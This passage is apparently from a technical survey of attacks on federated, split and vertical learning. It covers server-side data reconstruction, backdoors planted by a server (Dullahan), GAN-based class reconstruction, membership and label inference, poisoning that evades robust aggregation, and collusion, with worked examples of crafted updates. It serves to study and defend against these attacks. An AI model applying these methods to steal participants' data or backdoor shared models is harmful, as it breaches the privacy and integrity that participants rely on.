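If a server recovers a blend of two rows from a table of incomes, the result looks like any other row, whereas a blend of two photographs is visibly wrong. *No More Guessing*, from April 2026, describes an attack that lets the server identify which of its reconstructions are correct.

This server knows only the range of each feature in the data. It can set every weight and bias in the model and change them each round, but it cannot add layers, change how they connect or replace the activation functions. The clients load the weights they receive without checking them and return one exact gradient computed on all their records.

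The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights and different thresholds, which cuts the data into slices much like Fowl and colleagues' bins. It doesn't know where the records lie, so it starts with wide slices, discards the empty ones and divides the rest in the next round. Before each round it also draws new random weights for the last layer, which changes every record's error signal.

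The new error signals make the check possible. Suppose a slice contains only the record $(2, 1)$. One round might give the server $0.5 \times (2, 1) = (1, 0.5)$ and the next $0.3 \times (2, 1) = (0.6, 0.3)$. These point in the same direction because both are multiples of one record. If the slice also contains $(0, 4)$, the first round might give $(1, 2.5)$ and the second, with signals of 0.3 and 0.1, $(0.6, 0.7)$. These point in different directions, so the server knows it must divide the slice further. *No More Guessing* proves that, under mild conditions, the general form of this test gives the right answer with probability 1.

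The main experiment used 2,048 records from a dataset on American incomes and a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The server recovered every record in 11 rounds and had confirmed them all by the twelfth. An earlier attack of the same type needed 20 rounds, even with its settings tuned to the private data. After four rounds, the earlier attack had produced nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and its server could not tell them apart. The new attack also recovers the value that the model is learning to predict, such as a person's income.

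The attack needs the same client to return gradients on the same records about a dozen times, which limits where it applies. In the Gboard training run described earlier, no phone took part more than eight times. A consortium of hospitals or banks that trains on fixed tables for many rounds fits much better. The attack also needs a fully connected network, though these are common for tabular data. Random noise on the gradients would probably spoil the comparison of directions, but *No More Guessing* leaves defences of this kind to future work.

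### Backdoors planted by the server

A server can also tamper with the model itself. In split learning it holds most of the layers, so it seems to be in a good position to plant a backdoor, but it never sees the training data and so can't add a trigger to it. *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team's early server-side attacks did so poorly that the team judged split learning to be robust against them. A second team succeeded by steering the client with altered gradients, as FSHA does, but only in the vanilla protocol, where the server has the labels.

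Dullahan works in the U-shaped protocol, and its server alters no message during training. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The server trains a surrogate for the client's first layers, using auxiliary data and a discriminator, much as SDAR does.
2. It runs images carrying the trigger through the surrogate and finds which activations the trigger changes most.
3. It has no labels, so it groups the outputs of its own layers into clusters and picks one cluster to stand for the class it wants the model to predict.
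4. After training ends, it adjusts its own layers so that the trigger's activations lead to that cluster. It also retrains them on activations recorded earlier, to preserve accuracy on normal inputs.

The server needs unlabelled data from the same domain as the client's training set, about 10% as large and with no overlap. Pu and colleagues consider servers with and without knowledge of the client's architecture. They report high success rates on three datasets and three models, with little loss of accuracy.

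This attack is hard to classify as passive or active. Every message the server sends during training follows the protocol, so by Zhu and colleagues' definition the attack is passive until training ends. A client that inspected every gradient would find nothing wrong and would then use a corrupted model.

### Would the clients notice?

Du and colleagues call malicious behaviour "over-assumed", referring to conspicuous models such as one with a huge layer at the front or a final layer consisting mostly of zeros. They also cite work that detects such models from their unusual gradients. In their view, a server has to choose between an attack that works and one that stays hidden.

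Some researchers who design these attacks consider other such attacks easy to notice. Boenisch and colleagues write that clients could easily spot the many identical rows in Fowl and colleagues' layer and the zeroed weights in Wen and colleagues' attack. Wen and colleagues dismiss changes to the architecture as "unrealistic and conspicuous", although four of their paper's five authors had proposed one a few months earlier in *Robbing the Fed*. There, Fowl and colleagues had argued that even a person reading through the weights would struggle to find the module.

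Fowl and colleagues disagree with Du and colleagues about which assumption needs defending. They find the *honest* server "contrived", since a party that wants the data and controls the server has no reason to follow the protocol. Boenisch and colleagues add that keeping data on the device is meant to stop exactly this kind of attacker, whether a dishonest company or a rogue employee.

Whether a malicious model is caught depends largely on who checks it. Hospitals with their own engineers can compare each model they receive with the last one and refuse a strange one. Phone owners don't inspect models, and the app that could inspect them usually comes from the company that runs the server. Fowl and colleagues describe a more plausible case for phones, in which one company runs a federated platform and lets other organisations train models on it. An outside organisation could then submit a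 malicious model but couldn't change the app. The company could screen the models, so whether the attack works would depend on how carefully it does so.

Fowl and colleagues' attack can succeed in one round, so a client has to check the weights before it computes an update. FSHA takes a thousand steps or more, which gives a client time to become suspicious and stop.

Pasquini and colleagues doubt that split-learning clients would become suspicious, because no client has the whole network to test and the server reports training progress. They consider detection easier in federated learning, where every client has the full model. But split-learning clients might be able to detect FSHA because its loss, $\log(1 - D(f(X)))$, contains no labels, whereas an honest server's gradient depends on them. A client in the vanilla protocol could send the same batch twice, the second time with wrong labels,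 and see whether the gradient changes much.

Zhu and colleagues cite two defences against FSHA, SplitGuard (by the team behind UnSplit) and the Gradients Scrutinizer (by Fu and colleagues). Both detect tampered gradients. Later malicious-server attacks are designed to pass such checks, so a detector's success against FSHA is good evidence that it protects clients from FSHA, but much weaker evidence that it would protect them from a new attack.

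## Attacking from the position of a client

A federated client has the model and can use its own examples for the same task as auxiliary data, which a server has to collect or guess. But the client sees the other clients' updates only as part of an average.

The client can improve this view slightly by subtracting its own share. Suppose four clients with datasets of equal size change one weight by 0.04, 0.10, −0.02 and 0.04, so the average change is 0.04. The first client multiplies the average by four, subtracts its own 0.04 and learns that the other three changes add up to 0.12. It cannot tell whether those changes were 0.10, −0.02 and 0.04 or 0.04 each.

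A split-learning client does not have the server's layers, $g$, but it can send them any activations it likes and get a gradient back. This gives it more access to $g$ than a passive server has to the client's layers, $f$.

### Drawing a class the attacker has never seen

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, showed how one participant could use the shared model to picture another's data. In one of their examples the victim has handwritten 3s and 1s, and the attacker has only 1s. The attack runs as follows:

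1. Everyone trains honestly until the model is reasonably accurate.
2. The attacker downloads the model and trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to produce images that the model classifies as 3s.
3. It gives these fake 3s a label that no real image has, trains its copy of the model on them and uploads the result.
4. The victim's next round of training has to separate real 3s from the fakes. The model therefore learns finer details of real 3s, which the generator can exploit in the next round.

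The attacker trains the generator without any real images of a 3. The attacker needs only the model's structure and the names of the classes, and the protocol supplies both. Secure aggregation doesn't help, because the attack uses the combined model rather than individual updates. Hitaj and colleagues also found that adding noise to protect single records didn't stop the attack as long as the model still learned. They concluded that collaborative learning could be worse for privacy than sending all the data to one company, because any participant in collaborative learning could attack any other.

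That conclusion is too strong, because the attack recovers a typical member of a class, not a particular record. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, ran a similar attack on a model that classifies faces by gender and got a generic female face. The images resemble the training data only when all members of a class look alike, as with handwritten digits or a face-recognition model that has one class per person. Hitaj and colleagues used these two kinds of data. A typical record can still be sensitive, and they give the example of a victim whose records all come from cancer patients.

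Melis and colleagues also object that the attack assumes one participant owns all the examples of the target class. In the protocol that Hitaj and colleagues attacked, participants took turns updating the shared model. In federated averaging, the server instead averages the attacker's false update with all the others, and *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (2018) argues that this makes the false update's influence trivial.

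Pasquini and colleagues adapted the attack to U-shaped split learning. To train its generator, the attacking client needs a gradient that has passed through the server's middle layers. But the server also updates those layers each time it returns a gradient, which spoils the training. The client avoids this by multiplying the gradient it sends by 0.00001, so that the server's weights hardly change, and multiplying the gradient it gets back by 100,000. This restores the gradient to its original scale because a layer's backward pass is linear, so scaling the incoming gradient scales the outgoing one by the same factor.

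With ten honest clients and one attacker, the generator learned to produce recognisable digits and faces after 10,000 training steps. Not having the middle layers therefore made little difference to this attack. The server could notice the tiny gradients, but Pasquini and colleagues point out that honest clients also send small ones for examples the model already classifies confidently.

### Properties and membership

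Melis and colleagues looked for traits that have nothing to do with the model's task. Their attacker is a participant with two sets of auxiliary data, one with the trait and one without. In each round, the attacker uses the current shared model to compute updates on batches from both sets, and trains a small classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart. It then subtracts its own share from the real update and applies the classifier to the remainder.

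With two participants and a model trained to recognise gender, the attacker ranked every batch that showed people in sunglasses above every batch that didn't. It could also usually tell when a particular person appeared in a batch, even if half the photographs were of other people. Melis and colleagues explain that the lower layers of a network learn to separate images by many features, including ones that the task doesn't need.

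The attack weakens as participants are added. Melis and colleagues measure its success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a batch with the trait above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On photographs of faces, AUC was still about 0.8 with 12 participants, then fell as more were added. Some people who wrote online reviews could still be identified among 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words. Under federated averaging, where each update covers a participant's whole dataset, Melis and colleagues looked for photographs of four people, in tests with three and five participants. They detected only two of the four, even though photographs of the person made up 80% of the victim's data.

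A client in a large group may also learn that a trait is present without learning whose data has it. The client can sometimes infer this from when the trait appears. In one test, the victim joined after 250 rounds, and the attack's score rose almost at once.

Labelled data are easy to find for sunglasses but hard to find for a particular person, because the attacker needs other photographs of that person. As a client, the attacker receives the model but not these examples.

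Among the defences that Melis and colleagues tried, dropout made the attack slightly stronger. Participant-level differential privacy would limit every attack of this kind, but with up to 30 participants the noise kept the model from learning anything. The researchers think this defence needs thousands of participants.

The attacker that Melis and colleagues describe can also train its copy of the model to recognise the trait alongside the main task, which makes the shared model separate data with the trait from data without it more clearly. They call this attack active but the attacker honest-but-curious, because it sends correctly formed messages and the protocol doesn't check how it computed them. The attacker would be malicious by the definition Zhu and colleagues use for servers. A defence that checks only the format of updates cannot catch this client.

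#### Client and server compared

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) measures the effect of the attacker's role most directly, by running the same membership inference attack from both positions. Training pushes the gradient of the loss on each training record towards zero, so a record with an unusually small gradient was probably in the training set. The attacker computes this gradient for a candidate record on several successive versions of the model and feeds the results to a classifier.

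In the active version, the attacker changes the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the candidate record and sends them out. If another participant has the record, that participant's training quickly lowers the loss again; otherwise, the loss stays high. An active server can also isolate a client by sending it a model that omits everyone else's updates.

The table gives the share of correct answers with four participants. Half the candidates were members, so guessing would give 50%. The last column is for a server that both raises the loss and isolates the client.

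| Data and model | Client, passive | Client, active | Server, passive | Server, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 87.3% |
| Hospital discharge records | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| Shopping records | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 82.5% |

In every row, the passive server is at least as accurate as the active client. A client gains three to five points by attacking actively, while a passive server is four to twelve points more accurate than a passive client. Clients also become less accurate as the group grows. On CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, a passive client was right 89.0% of the time with two participants and 67.2% with five.

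The CIFAR-100 rows probably overstate how well a client can attack, because the dataset was too small to give each participant separate images, and the same image often appeared in several participants' data. The accuracies also depend on half of the candidates being members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, and the attack made errors equally often on members and non-members, then at 72.2% accuracy only about 2.6% of the records it flagged would be members.

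The attacker in these federated tests had a great deal of prior knowledge. On CIFAR-100, it trained its classifier on 15,000 records that it knew were members. The attack may not depend heavily on this knowledge. On centrally trained models, Nasr and colleagues compared it with an attack in which the attacker has data that overlaps the training set but doesn't know which records overlap. Attack accuracy fell from 74.3% to 71.2% with DenseNet and hardly changed with AlexNet.

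Membership inference also tends to work better later in training. A passive server inferred membership correctly 57.4% of the time after watching five early rounds and 85.1% of the time after watching five much later ones. Reconstruction by gradient inversion tends to work best early on, before the gradients shrink. A client that joins only at the end of training therefore avoids much of the risk of reconstruction but faces more risk of membership inference.

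Recent work has mostly developed the active version. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, describes an attack in which the client deliberately trains on wrong labels, such as 1s marked as 7s. The client then records how the model's confidence changes over the following rounds and trains a classifier to recognise the pattern that members produce. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) describes another attack that uses poisoning to infer membership.

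Attacks on language models now try to determine whether one client's current training data include a given text. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) allows the attacker to be a server, an auditor or another client, and gives it no private knowledge of the victim. The server sees the victim's update separately, but a client in a group of ten sees it mixed with eight others even after removing its own, so at best it can usually conclude that some client trained on the text.

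### Labels in vertical learning

In the insurance example of vertical learning, the wearable firm has no labels and might want to know which applicants the insurer has marked as high risk. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, divide the ways of finding out into three types, which later papers have adopted:

- **Direct.** If the active party only adds up the parties' outputs and has no top model, the gradient it returns gives the label away through the pattern that UnSplit uses: only the entry for the true class is negative. A gradient of $(-0.8,\ 0.7,\ 0.1)$ means that the label is the first class.
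- **Passive.** The party trains its local model as the protocol requires, then adds a small classifier on top and trains it on a few labelled examples.
- **Active.** The party speeds up its own learning, for example by raising its learning rate, so that the top model comes to rely more on its outputs. Those outputs then carry more information about the labels.

The passive type needs very few labels. According to *LADSG* (2025), Fu and colleagues gave the attacker 0.08% of the training labels, which for CIFAR-10 would be 40 of 50,000, or four per class. The insurer's partner might get that many from its own staff who had applied for a policy. It already has the local model, so these labels are the only extra knowledge it needs.

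*LEA* (2026), the Label Enumeration Attack, removes even this requirement. According to a table in the paper, several older label inference attacks work only with two classes, and one needs to know how common each label is. LEA works with any number of classes and needs no auxiliary knowledge, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of classes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, doubt that the passive attacks are as strong as they look. These attacks assume that a well-trained local model produces outputs that group by label. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured how much information about the label each layer's output contained, on five image datasets. The top model's best layer scored 13 to 307 times as high as the local model's best layer. The local models' scores also fell as the number of passive parties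 rose from one to as many as 16. They conclude that local models mainly extract features, and that the top model links features to labels.

The attacks worked anyway, they argue, because the images in standard datasets already fall into groups that match their labels, as images labelled "7" all look like 7s. When they changed the task so that the labels no longer matched these groups, the attacks did much worse or failed. A wearable firm's chances of success would therefore depend on whether its data already separate high-risk applicants from the rest. Heart-rate records might do this for health insurance but probably wouldn't for car insurance.

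The experiments support this better than the accompanying proof does. According to the proof, information about the label grows with each layer. But a layer's output is a fixed function of its input, so it cannot contain more information about the label than the input did. The measured growth probably occurs because the label becomes easier for the measuring tool to read with each layer.

They propose moving the cut so that the active party runs more of the layers and the passive parties fewer. Moving it by one layer helped substantially, and moving it by three reduced the attacks to guessing. They describe the defence as free of overhead, but it may make the passive parties' data easier to reconstruct, because every passive reconstruction attack in split learning got better as the client's part of the network got shallower. A defence that hides the insurer's labels from the wearable firm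 could therefore expose the firm's heart-rate records to the insurer.

Label inference is often only the first step of an attack. To plant a backdoor, a party has to link its trigger to a chosen class, so it needs to know which records belong to that class. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe a method that uses the gradients the top model returns. The attacker replaces its output for one person with its output for another. If the two people have different labels, the top model makes a larger error and returns a larger gradient. Starting from one known member of the target class, the attacker can find others by making such swaps and checking the size of the gradient.

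Khan and Michalas make the same distinction within split learning. In the U-shaped protocol, the client has the labels, so it can attach a trigger to some of its own examples and relabel them. When the server has the labels and the client has only the features, the client has to infer the labels first.

### Poisoning from one seat among many

A client that wants to corrupt the model sends a false update, and the average limits the damage. With $K$ clients of equal size, each has a share of only $1/K$. An attacker $a$ that wants the average to come out at $w^*$ has to send

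$$w_a = K w^* - \sum_{k \ne a} w_k.$$

Suppose nine honest clients return 0.52 for some weight, and the attacker wants the average of all ten to be 0.30. It sends $3.00 - 4.68 = -1.68$. Hitting 0.30 exactly requires knowing what the others sent, but a rough estimate is nearly as good. If the attacker assumes they sent 0.51, it sends $-1.59$, and the average comes out at 0.309. A poisoner therefore needs very little knowledge to attack plain averaging. If clients report their own dataset sizes, the attacker can also increase its share of the average by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

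A value of −1.68 among nine values of 0.52 is easy to spot, which is why researchers designed robust aggregation rules. A trimmed mean, for example, drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. To get past such a rule, the attacker has to send false values that are close to the honest ones.

Say the weight was 0.50 before the round, eight honest clients return values from 0.49 to 0.55 that average 0.52, and two attackers each return 0.48. The server drops the two lowest values and the two highest. The lowest two are the attackers' own, but the highest two are honest, and they are the ones that supported the change most strongly:

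| | Values the server averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients only | 0.51, 0.52, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.520 |
| With two attackers | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.512 |

The step shrinks from 0.020 to 0.012. A reduction this large for every weight in every round can slow training considerably, and nothing the attackers sent looks strange.

Attackers who control clients differ in whether they know the honest clients' updates and whether they know the rule the server uses to combine updates. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks that push the model in the opposite direction from honest training. They studied attackers that see every client's update and attackers that see only the updates of clients they control. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, varied the two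 kinds of knowledge separately. Their weakest attacker, which has neither, estimates the honest updates from its own clients. It keeps its false update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

Because the attacker is a client, it can train honestly on its own data to estimate what honest updates look like, and then send a different update. The estimate gets worse when clients' data differ widely, as one hospital's patients may differ from another's, but the honest updates are then also more spread out, which makes a malicious update harder to detect.

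#### How many attackers?

Both papers usually gave the attacker 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that for systems of phones a realistic share is 0.1% or less, and that at such shares even simple defences that need little computation are enough. The Japanese keyboard model mentioned earlier drew on 17.8 million devices. Controlling 20% of them would take about 3.6 million phones, and controlling 0.1% would still take 17,800. At 0.1%, a round with 1,000 randomly chosen phones includes none of the attacker's phones about 37% of the time.

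The argument doesn't apply to small consortia. If ten hospitals train together, one dishonest member makes up 10% of the federation, which is the smallest share an attacker can have. The large shares in experiments are therefore reasonable for a consortium with a dishonest or hacked member, but unrealistic for a keyboard app. The hospitals know one another, though, and can take a cheating member to court, which is harder to do with an anonymous phone user.

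Shabbir and colleagues studied label flipping in split learning, an attack in which malicious clients train on deliberately wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, recall for the attacked class (the share of its images that the model labels correctly) fell by 12.58% when 10% of the clients were malicious and by up to 47.31% when half were. This attacker needs no knowledge of $g$, the aggregation rule or anyone else's data. Robust aggregation rules are also harder to apply when clients take turns, because the server never has simultaneous updates to compare. Khan and Michalas add that the server cannot check the labels, since it never sees the raw data.

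Poisoning can aid inference attacks in federated learning too. Shi and colleagues cite an attack in which a malicious client changes the shared model's parameters so that one record stands out in the gradient, much as a malicious server would. The client does this through its ordinary updates, which it can shape to pass robust aggregation.

Protecting clients from the server can make poisoning harder to catch, because a server that sees only a sum, or only encrypted updates, cannot compare individual updates. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection and Availability*. The clients train on fully encrypted updates and from time to time release a separate, noisy copy of the model for people to inspect. In a test on handwritten characters, the final loss was 1.09,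 compared with 2.37 when the clients added noise to every update. Someone inspecting the noisy copy could see that the model was getting worse, but would have trouble identifying the client responsible.

### Coalitions

Everything so far assumes that attackers work alone, and several protections hold only if they do. In one encrypted scheme that Yıldırım and colleagues review, all clients share one secret key, so the server can read every update if a single client gives it the key. In another, each client has a piece of the key, and the scheme fails only if all the clients but one collude.

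*Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can help one another across machine learning in general, and most of its cases don't involve federated or split learning. It distinguishes two forms of collusion. In the first, one attacker poisons the training data to make the model memorise more, which makes membership inference easier for another attacker. In the second, one attack on a finished model produces knowledge that another attack needs.

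For the second form, they say the knowledge can be a better auxiliary dataset, a closer match to the distribution of the training data, a more faithful imitation of the model, or a better idea of its architecture. The reconstruction attacks in the earlier sections differ in these same assumptions. Their opening example is an attacker who sends many queries to a model to find an input that fools it. The attacker has no use for most of the answers, but someone else could use them to train an imitation of the model. The two could split the cost, or one could sell the answers to the other. Duddu and colleagues used their framework to predict five combinations that nobody had tried, and confirmed them by experiment.

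Split learning gives a simple example of this. A passive server with no auxiliary data and no knowledge of the client's layers is the weakest attacker in the ordering described earlier, and no attack is known to work for it. Suppose one client among many helps the server. If the clients take turns and pass $f$ along, the helper has its architecture and current weights. The helper also has its own private records, which are probably similar to the other clients', and can compute the activations for each of them. The server then has the pairs of inputs and activations that a simulator is meant to replace, and can train a decoder on them directly. Its messages to the other clients still follow the protocol exactly, so those clients see nothing unusual.

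If the server decides who can join, it may not need to persuade a real client to help, because it can enrol a fake one. The fake client has no private records, but it still receives the client model $f$ when its turn comes, and the server can then run any public images through $f$. Clients can make this harder by checking who the other participants are, which is feasible for ten hospitals but not for a million phone owners.

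In vertical learning, the obvious coalition is between passive parties. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that each party's outputs contain less information about the labels as the features are divided among more parties. Two parties that pooled their outputs would regain some of that information, and if they also pooled the few labels each had collected, they would have more examples to train on. The two firms could do all of this after training, so the insurer would see nothing unusual.
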